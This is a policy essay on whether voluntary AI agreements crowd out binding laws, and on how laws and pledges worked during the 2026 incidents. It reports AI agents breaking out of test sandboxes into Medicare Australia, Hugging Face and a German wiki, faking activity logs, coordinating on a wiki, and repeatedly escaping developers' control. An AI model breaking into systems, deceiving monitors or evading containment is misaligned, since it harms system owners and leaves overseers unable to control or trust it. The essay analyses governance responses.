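Weak agreements grew stronger only when a person or body was responsible for continuing the work. The Seoul plan for thresholds was more precise than the Vienna Convention, but nobody was responsible for continuing it. The climate case shows that a secretariat isn't enough if reluctant parties can hold up every decision. State legislators had an advantage over summit hosts because they could pass laws by majority vote, and those laws bind companies that object.

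In AI, the measures that grew have mostly been those that place little burden on large developers, such as publishing frameworks and reporting incidents. New York legislators dropped the stop rule, and Newsom vetoed the stricter bill in California. The ozone case offers more hope, since governments began with vague duties and went on to phase out a profitable industry's main products. They had alarming evidence, substitutes that kept refrigerators running, and a trade ban that discouraged countries from staying out of the agreement. A frontier AI developer that has to stop has no equivalent product to sell instead, although good enough safeguards might serve the same purpose.

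Measures that have grown stronger can also be weakened again. Illinois tried to prevent this by letting a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's rules only if that standard also requires independent audits that are at least as strict. But this condition applies only while the state law remains in force. Congress could override all three state laws with a weaker federal one, and under its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

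## Can a weak agreement stand in the way of a strong one?

Critics of voluntary agreements fear crowding out, in which a weak measure lowers the chance that anyone adopts a stronger one. A voluntary agreement can't override stronger state laws, as a weak federal law can.

A weak agreement could stand in the way of a strong one in several ways. Voters hear that companies have signed something and conclude that somebody is handling the problem. Legislators, who have other work, wait to see how the agreement turns out. In later talks, companies treat the signed text as the most anyone can reasonably ask, so a person who wants more appears to be reopening a settled matter. Joining an agreement also improves a company's reputation, which matters most to a company with a bad record. Such a company may join for that reason and change little.

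Weak measures can also help strong ones. Companies' voluntary frameworks, for example, made California's law on frontier AI easier to pass. Most of the evidence on whether weak measures help more than they hinder comes from outside AI.

### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) ran experiments with three groups that often demand environmental rules: voters, environmental activists and government officials. They told participants about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how much government regulation those participants then wanted. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups, even the activists, less inclined to seek much stricter rules.

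The crowding-out effect appeared only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. Breadth seems to be what makes a voluntary programme a persuasive substitute for law, which is a problem for anyone who wants a broad agreement now and a strong law later. A host who seeks as many signatures as possible may also be maximising this effect.

Companies may know that a weak measure can hold off a stronger one. In a 2019 article for his business school, Stanford GSB, Malhotra wrote that companies may go beyond what the law requires to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are solving the problem themselves. He suggested that stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply, may keep the government from imposing a tax.

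David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found a similar effect when the mild measure was a government policy. As they recount in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, the economist Richard Thaler remarked in 2017 that the only source anyone gave for such an effect was an opinion piece Loewenstein had co-written. So they tested it in six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Introducing a green energy default, which signs households up for renewable electricity unless they opt out, lowered support for a carbon tax.

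The researchers think the default gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the default no longer reduced support for the tax once participants learned how little the default would achieve, or how the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Participants still supported the default as much as before when they learned how small its effect was.

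Other research points the other way. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* compares two predictions about how the public reacts when companies announce that they have changed their practices. People might decide that a law is unnecessary, or the announcement might persuade them that the issue needs one. The results suggest that these announcements can increase support for legislation, though the effect depends on a person's politics. The study also reviews the argument that self-regulation can benefit society even when it displaces a law, if it is cheaper than a law and the companies are sincere.

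None of these experiments was about AI, and three differences affect how far they carry over.

A carbon tax costs households money, so a painless alternative is tempting. Most voters would not notice the cost of a law on frontier AI developers, so a weak measure should do less to reduce support for a strong one.

AI is harder for outsiders to judge than pollution. A resident can see a dirty river, but few people can tell whether a company's controls on its agents work. Voters therefore depend more on what companies tell them, which should make crowding out stronger.

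Participants in an experiment read what the researchers give them. In politics, opponents attack a weak agreement within hours, and their criticism supplies the kind of information that removed the effect in the carbon tax experiments. It is unclear how much of this information reaches ordinary voters, and press releases and headlines have described several of the AI texts as stronger than they were.

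The possibility of self-regulation can also cause delays, although it saves administrative costs. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad 2017) shows this in an economic model of companies, activists and a regulator who respond to one another over several periods. Who gains depends on whether the regulator is active. Without an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which helps activists and hurts the companies. When the regulator is active, companies can instead regulate themselves to hold off its rules. Delay may do little harm in an industry that changes slowly, but the models that an AI law is meant to cover may be two generations old by the time it passes.

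### A badge for the chemical industry

The best-known study of how a voluntary programme affects companies, rather than voters, concerns Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image. Members promised to follow codes of good environmental and safety practice. For more than a decade, the programme had no outside certification and no penalties for members that fell short.

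*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, compared the pollution of the programme's members with that of non-members, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. The programme had a disproportionate number of poor performers, and its members cut their pollution no faster than other chemical companies, and by some measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective industry self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

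*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) sorts the difficulties into three kinds. Adverse selection means that the label attracts the companies that most need it. Moral hazard means that a company with the label can relax, since nobody will take it away. Free riding means that companies outside the programme benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing any of the work.

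Companies weren't assigned to the programme at random. Some may have joined because they expected trouble over pollution, so the slower improvement might reflect the kind of company that joined. Lenox also said that the whole industry was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The study measures only whether the programme worked, so it can't show whether Congress would have passed a stricter law without it.

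Terry Yosie, speaking for the association in 2002, defended the programme by saying it had changed. He said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to join a security programme with third-party verification. So the weak version did grow stronger, but it took thirteen years.

AI offers a partial parallel. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems, both signed the White House accord of September 2026. That alone would fit adverse selection, but both companies also asked for binding federal oversight that month, which a company that only wants a label has little reason to do. Unlike Responsible Care, the accord requires an outside auditor from the start, though it too has no sanctions.

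### Does "may" achieve more than silence?

Crowding out can also happen within a text, when drafters settle for a flexible clause in place of a firm one. The resulting loss is hard to measure because governments choose the wording they sign. Global Anticorruption Blog's *More on International Principles for Anticorrution Agencies* (2015) explains that countries may pick firm language where they already know they can comply, and flexible language where they expect trouble complying. Firm wording would then seem to work better even if it had no effect.

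Katerina Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, found a text that largely avoids this problem. The Paris Principles of 1991, which have nothing to do with the AI summit in Paris, describe how a country should design a national human rights institution, an independent agency that promotes human rights. A handful of practitioners drafted them over a couple of days, and governments adopted them wholesale in 1993 in a non-binding resolution of the UN General Assembly. Good Authority, a political science site, notes that governments never got the chance to water them down. The mixture of firm and flexible wording was therefore close to an accident. (One flexible clause provides that an institution "may be authorized to hear and consider complaints".)

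Linos and Pegram recorded 22 institutional safeguards in the agencies of 107 countries. Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firm terms closely, although they were not bound to. Authoritarian states either ignored the flexibly worded tasks or put less effort into them. The data suggest that wording a task flexibly may be no different from leaving it out, in which case compromise gives up much more than negotiators tend to assume.

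A drafter who accepts "as appropriate" to keep a testing duty in an AI declaration believes she has saved half of it. If the human rights result carries over to AI, the duty may have no effect on the least willing signatories, and she may have given up something else to keep it. The same result supports firm soft law, because precise wording changed behaviour without legal force. It also fits the Seoul commitments, where a promise to produce a specific document by a deadline seems to have prompted several companies to act.

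The comparison is loose, though, because setting up an agency costs a government little and rarely threatens its power, whereas a company that stops a frontier model could lose its place in the market. Firm wording may work less well when so much money is at stake.

### Who used the White House accord, and for what

The accord is the closest thing so far to a test in AI policy of whether a weak agreement crowds out a stronger one, because senators were trying to pass stricter rules on the day the six companies signed it.

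Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, most openly used the industry's "statement of principles" as a reason not to legislate. On the morning before he and AI executives had lunch with President Trump, he was already hoping for voluntary guardrails. He thought the companies saw "the handwriting on the wall" and wanted to reassure investors, consumers and the public, as quoted in Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are 'Voluntary'* (2026). After the lunch, he told reporters about the statement, which included layers of internal and external review. He promised that Congress would keep deliberating but did not commit to a bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Trump answered "Because they're outstanding people" when reporters asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves.

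The accord almost certainly did not change Johnson's mind. Two weeks earlier he had argued that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race with China, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had told companies to go ahead and regulate themselves, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports. The reluctance goes back at least to 2024, when a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards, with little follow-up, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). By June 2026, the prospects for any federal AI law that year were narrowing daily, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. The Democratic senator Maria Cantwell replied "It's June" when a reporter asked whether Congress could still pass something.

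The most promising talks in the Senate had also stopped before the signing. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, had been working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risk. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, early on 29 September, that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the November elections.

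Later that day, the Democratic senator Mark Warner tried to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for those posing an imminent threat to national security. Warner said the bill was "as pared down as possible", so even the stricter option had already been cut back.

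Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department. He wanted a role for independent judges and said federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. He warned against legislating hastily and spoke of the race with China. In Roll Call's account, he didn't cite the accord.

So in September the accord gave one important politician, Johnson, an argument for a position he already held. That can still matter a little, because without the accord he would have had to defend doing nothing just after a series of frightening incidents, though he had managed that well enough two weeks earlier.

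Some Republicans saw the accord as a first step. Senator Thom Tillis talked about "getting the process started" and finding out which self-imposed rules the industry could work with, which might lead to some kind of certification. The accord's signatories also accept that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Who rejected it

Opponents quickly and publicly rejected the accord. On the Senate floor, the Democrat Brian Schatz asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history would voluntarily put safety before their share price. The next day, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, dismissed the "morally binding" pledge as unenforceable because a company could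 choose to stop being morally bound.

The subcommittee's chairman was a Republican, Josh Hawley, who wants developers to pay for harm done by agents they designed recklessly. He was as suspicious of companies that ask for regulation as of those that resist it. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as saying "No to them writing the regulations," and he also opposed any antitrust exemption. On the day of the accord, he had called for mandatory pre-release testing in a newspaper article.

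Another criticism is that a weak agreement could later become the most that anyone can ask. AI Central's commentary *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the accord asks for less than its signatories had publicly demanded that same month. If Congress one day codifies the accord, the signatories will have written their own law and complied with it in advance, while smaller developers will have to build safety teams and audit arrangements from nothing.

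It hasn't happened so far, and the accord has evidently not led legislators to ask for less. Two months after it, the proposals circulating in Congress included continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting, federal safety standards and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their systems, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to the article, there is no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, so these are still only proposals.

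The accord did not calm voters either. In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64% of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast. In an exit poll at the November midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). We can't know what the figure would have been without the accord, but it is not what one would expect if most people had concluded that somebody was handling the problem. The experiments on environmental programmes suggest that one reason is that only six companies signed, and Microsoft and Amazon were not among them.

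### Weak laws are a bigger obstacle than weak pledges

The elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress from January 2027, which created a new reason to pass a modest law quickly. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has long argued for federal AI standards, hoped to get his bill through the House before the new Congress met on 3 January. The bill would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models, a basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The Russian business daily Vedomosti reported this under the headline "Republicans in the US are trying to entrench weak AI regulation" (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026).

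The headline is a little unfair, because money and a legal footing for testing would be useful under almost any later law. Much depends on whether the final version overrides state laws, which Congress had not settled by December. A federal law that required less than the Illinois law and overrode it would remove the independent audits that the state already requires by law, whatever voters thought.

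Strong federal rules can also override state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. A supporter of strict rules could reasonably accept that exchange, but it is risky if negotiations are likely to weaken the federal duties and leave the override of state laws in place.

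States may move faster than Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in the same elections, and that many candidates had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance.

A dispute about electricity bills shows what legislators can gain by turning down a weak law. The Ratepayer Protection Act, meant to stop data centres from pushing up household bills, passed the House by 417 votes to 3. It would only have required state regulators to consider making companies pay. Senate Democrats blocked it a few weeks before the elections, when 57 senators voted to go ahead and 60 were needed. "They want it optional, which means zero," said their leader, Chuck Schumer, quoted in CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Hawley,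 who voted for it, admitted that he would like to do more but said, "on the other hand, is it better than nothing? Yeah," according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Block Data Center Bill Designed to Boost Husted's Campaign*.

On 9 November, six days after the elections, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a broader bill, which would direct the federal energy regulator to establish protections for ratepayers. Crowell & Moring note that it still faced amendments and a final vote. The senators who refused the weak bill therefore still had a broader one under consideration, at least for a time. Their refusal may not be a model for frontier AI, where no stronger bill has the support of 73 senators.

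### Ethics washing and "better than nothing"

Critics of voluntary AI principles often call them ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing. They argue that organisations adopt such principles mainly to look responsible and to keep binding rules away.

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of the 52 experts who wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, published in April 2019. He helped draft a set of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Other members objected to the phrase, and the final text treats such uses as "critical concerns". Metzinger complained in a newspaper article that industry was using ethics debates to delay or prevent effective law. In the same article, he called the guidelines the best text on the subject in the world.

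His two judgements are compatible, and later events partly supported both. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans certain kinds of social scoring, so the softened wording did not permanently keep that red line out of the law. But the Act does not cover military systems, so it contains no ban on autonomous weapons.

The charge is partly about motive, which makes it hard to prove, but a company's other lobbying offers some evidence. A company that signs a voluntary text while lobbying against every bill on the same subject probably wants the text as a shield. In June 2026, OpenAI was urging Congress to build on state laws, including the relatively strong one in Illinois, which Anthropic also supported. A company that only wanted to keep rules away would not do that. According to AI Central, Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, suspects the leading companies of wanting too much regulation.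 He has described their safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors with compliance costs.

Defenders of weak measures reply that nothing stronger was available. Whether that excuses a weak measure depends on how likely the stronger one was and how much the weak one reduced its chances. Suppose, as an illustration, that a strong law would achieve 6 units of good, and that a weak agreement does any good only if the strong law fails.

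| What the weak agreement achieves | Chance of the strong law without it | The agreement is still worth having if the chance with it stays above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 30% | about 28% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 5% | about 2% |

An effective agreement can be worth having even if it nearly halves the chance of a strong law, but one that achieves almost nothing does more harm than good if it lowers that chance by more than two or three percentage points. When a strong law is already very unlikely, even a feeble agreement can do little harm.

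In September 2026, the United States was probably close to the bottom two rows. The Senate talks had stalled, the Speaker wanted voluntary measures, and the president opposed most regulation, so there was little for the accord to displace.

The new Congress makes a strong law more likely, so the accord could do more harm if it stands in the way of one. Cruz himself hopes that the two parties will find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But Democrats lack the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster in the Senate, and neither house can override a veto without many Republicans, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) points out. Any AI law will therefore need Trump's signature, and he can respond to a bill by saying that the companies have already signed an accord with him.

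## What did the agreed measures do during the AI incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had got into other organisations' systems without permission. This was close to what 28 countries had worried about at Bletchley. The incidents show which of the earlier promises, laws and institutes did anything after a breach.

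Three cases have enough of a public record to compare. All dates are in 2026.

| | Medicare portal, Australia | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 19 June | 9 to 13 July | Anthropic found the cases in July, in a review of past tests |
| What applied | Company promises with no duty to tell victims; no dedicated AI safety law in Australia | The EU's AI Act, though lawyers dispute this; not California's SB 53 | The same |
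| Who heard, and when | A public inbox at the agency, 10 September; the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute nine days later | Hugging Face found the breach and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI told the European Commission, and the public on 21 July | The Commission, then the public on 30 July |
| Who investigated | OpenAI, the agency, a government taskforce and an inquiry | Both companies, two outside research groups, the Commission, California's attorney general | Anthropic and the Commission |
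| What changed | A rapid review; an AI law planned for 2027 | New safeguards, a training pause and a lawsuit | A pause in some training; formal EU proceedings likely |

### Three months to reach the prime minister's office

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delays in the Medicare case using documents released to the Australian parliament in November. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's security team had recorded this by 12 August, after going back through billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge, at its public address for reporting security flaws. Staff first saw the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's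 AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The delay totalled 92 days. Up to 54 of them passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, 29 more before it wrote to anyone in Australia, and nine inside the government. A reporting duty could have shortened the 29 days. Counting from OpenAI's record of 12 August, California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August, and the 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois will apply from January 2027 would have expired on 15 August. But those deadlines are for telling the states' own officials, and neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments require a company to notify the owner of a system its model has entered.

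OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. It later said it should have shared its first findings sooner, and it listed other Australian services that its models had accessed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. At a later hearing, the company admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

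The government was slow too, and the summits might easily have helped with this. Australia signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul and later set up an institute to deal with advanced AI, yet the company that had just found a breach wrote to a general tip-off address. None of the five summit texts provides for an agreed contact point for AI incidents in each country, although this would have placed no burden on developers and it is hard to imagine any camp refusing it.

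Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, noticed the break-in and ended it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI worked out only some days later that its own tests were the source, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check more than 140,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic then disclosed that it had found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Meta disclosed an incident soon afterwards. KQED points out that silence from the other developers doesn't mean they had nothing to report.

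### Where the responses came from

| Response | Origin | Link to an earlier measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reports to the Commission | Binding law | Documented |
| The Commission's information requests | Binding law | Documented |
| California's lawsuit | Binding law, though not the state's AI law | Documented for OpenAI's public assurances, not for any joint commitment |
| Australia's taskforce and review | Government decision | None documented |
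| Outside review of the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI's decision | Plausible, through the Seoul commitments |
| Training pauses | Companies' decisions | Plausible, through their safety frameworks |

None of these responses clearly began with a safety institute or a joint company commitment. The institutes test models that companies hand over, whereas these breaches occurred during companies' own tests and training. That explains why the institutes played a small part in the first weeks, but it also shows how little of a developer's work they cover.

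The voluntary commitments had no procedure for incidents. The incidents influenced the commitments more clearly than the reverse, by prompting new promises. For example, the White House accord of September calls for controls against hacking by models, which none of the earlier company texts had mentioned.

The legislators who wrote the three state AI laws also sought a voluntary measure. On 4 September, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading companies to agree on a joint framework for the pace of development, which third parties would verify. They said it should not replace laws, but AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The companies' accord later that month did not address the pace of development.

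### Europe's reporting duty

The clearest effect of an agreed measure was that OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the incidents. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had briefed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

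The companies may have reported because the law already required it, even though the Commission could not yet fine them for failing to do so. They may also have wanted to make a good impression on a regulator that would soon be able to fine them. The public record doesn't show why they reported, but both reasons depend on the law.

A second report concerned a German wiki for developers. Four security researchers found that, between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used it as their own noticeboard. On 7 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but declined to say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how promptly the company reported the incident.

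The Commission sent its first formal information requests on 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets, which press reports often conflate. One covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and transparency, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October Commissioner Henna Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies among the recipients (dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)).

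According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said in November that the Commission had first asked the companies, in August, what they had in place, and that it sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents only on 6 November. Some accounts instead present the August requests as questions about the breaches. By Virkkunen's account, more than three months passed between the July disclosures and the first formal questions about them.

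Virkkunen also acknowledged the limits of the reporting duty. The companies had filed reports, she said, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Sometimes the companies themselves didn't know what their agents were doing.

This last problem is the hardest for any reporting rule to solve, because a deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident does nothing while the company is unaware of it. Hugging Face and the four researchers, all outside the companies, found two of these cases. Better monitoring inside the companies would probably have brought the news out earlier than a shorter deadline would have.

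The Act also may not cover these cases, because it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption means the Act doesn't apply. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, the Act would probably cover the German wiki case too, but it would be hard to apply to the Medicare portal, which serves Australians.

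OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's requests by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which might avoid the dispute about testing. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

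### The breach that California's law missed

California's SB 53 had been in force for half a year when agents broke into Hugging Face. The law's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), call timely incident reports to the government "essential". But at a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the state's emergency services office said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

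The threshold is high partly because legislators raised it. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, one change to the bill reduced certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm", and another cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. KQED reports that the bill's supporters softened it to overcome industry pushback. The narrower incident categories are the best example in the record of softened wording that later mattered in practice, although the committee's summary doesn't establish that the wider version would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

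One category of incident in the final law requires no injury. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it applies when a model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test meant to bring it out doesn't count. Mission Local reports that agents in the Hugging Face case faked parts of their activity logs, and the test was meant to measure their hacking skill. An official who wanted a report could perhaps have argued that this was enough. The office took the narrower view, and a spokesperson said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

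Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, thinks the vetoed bill would have covered the breach. He is not neutral, but OpenAI, which had opposed that bill, came to share part of his view. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It wanted the law to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

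The Medicare breach comes close to that description, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it nine days earlier. OpenAI told Australia about the breach twenty days after asking for the stronger law. The delay may just mean that the policy staff and security staff weren't talking to each other, but it is a good argument for a legal deadline.

The New York and Illinois laws share California's narrow definition of an incident, so a developer whose agents repeated the Hugging Face breach would probably not have to report it in those states either.

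### A lawsuit under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances about close monitoring and secure test environments while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had got out.

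A company that doesn't do what it tells the public may therefore face a claim for deception, even if nobody wrote a penalty into its promise. The promises at issue are OpenAI's own statements about its safeguards, and any connection to the Seoul commitments is only plausible. Bonta had also signed a binding agreement with OpenAI in 2025, when the company restructured. It required security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

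During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that no reporting rule had brought out. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company had made 27 of those incidents public by the time of the suit, and adds that the total doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. Bonta complains that OpenAI otherwise answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted letters.

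No court has tested these claims yet. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though the court could count violations in other ways. The state also wants an order that changes how the company tests its models, which would matter far more than the fine.

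### What the companies decided for themselves

OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face breach, and they published their findings in late August. The review fits the loose Seoul wording on involving outsiders, but Mission Local presents the access as OpenAI's choice, and the company set the terms. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The Medicare breach fell one week outside that period. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the problem.

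An auditor with a legal mandate would presumably have refused such terms. The public still learned much more from the review than from SB 53, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

In August OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs, research and customer products continued. Earlier that month it had slowed work on an unreleased model, Astra, over "critical" cyber risk. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's safety framework, so the framework probably shaped that decision. The framework's link to the two-week pause is weaker, and OpenAI already had a framework before Seoul. Anthropic suspended some training too.

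These pauses are the closest any developer has come to the stop rule. They happened after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their promises to pause, according to the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, cited by KQED. The companies responded more to a frightening incident than they had to a written threshold, and each decided how long its own pause should last.

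The Next Web also reports a Business Insider journalist's cynical reading, that OpenAI got to advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. A Google DeepMind employee who had signed a call for a way to slow the race worried that only the leaders are in a position to ease off, and asked whether xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

OpenAI says it has strengthened its controls on agents, isolated its test environments more thoroughly and invested in stepping in faster when a model misbehaves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint alleges that on 20 September, after a first round of these improvements, an agent got out of its test environment during a training run. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before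 human reviewers stepped in. Neither the Seoul commitments nor SB 53 sets a deadline for a company to stop a run after it detects a problem.

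## Is a measure robust because nobody objects to it?

A measure that no camp objects to is not necessarily robust, meaning useful however AI develops. The EU's binding rules had the clearest documented effect during the incidents of 2026, although Meta had refused to sign the code that explains how to follow them. Nobody has documented any effect of the New Delhi Declaration, which 90 countries endorsed. A negotiator who wants a measure to be both robust and free of objections has to check for each.

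A promise that AI should benefit all of humanity is acceptable to all sides, but it would help little whether AI systems escape human control or only become slightly better chatbots. Mandatory outside testing of frontier models would probably be useful in most futures, but much of the growth camp objects to it. An agreed contact for AI incidents in every country might well be both acceptable to all sides and useful in most futures.

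Negotiators quickly notice when people find a measure unacceptable, because objectors complain at the meetings. But nobody at those meetings can prove that a measure will be useless in 2030.

### Choosing without a forecast

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes that the OECD's scenarios for AI up to 2030 range from a plateau to accelerating progress, and that current evidence can't rule out any of them. A government that plans for only one of them may write rules that fail in the others.

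Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed robust decision making at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The method is meant for "deep uncertainty", where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how good or bad those outcomes would be. The camps in AI policy disagree about all three.

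The book recalls that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to predict life in the 1990s. One foresaw that businesses would communicate electrically, and another thought three hours would make a long working day. Some of the predictions turned out to be good, but nobody in 1893 could have known which. The book concludes that planners should stop looking for the best forecast and test their plans against many futures.

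The method works roughly as follows.

1. Analysts list the possible policies, the uncertain factors, the standards by which different people would judge the results, and the relationships that connect them.
2. A computer combines policies with plausible futures to produce between hundreds and millions of scenarios.
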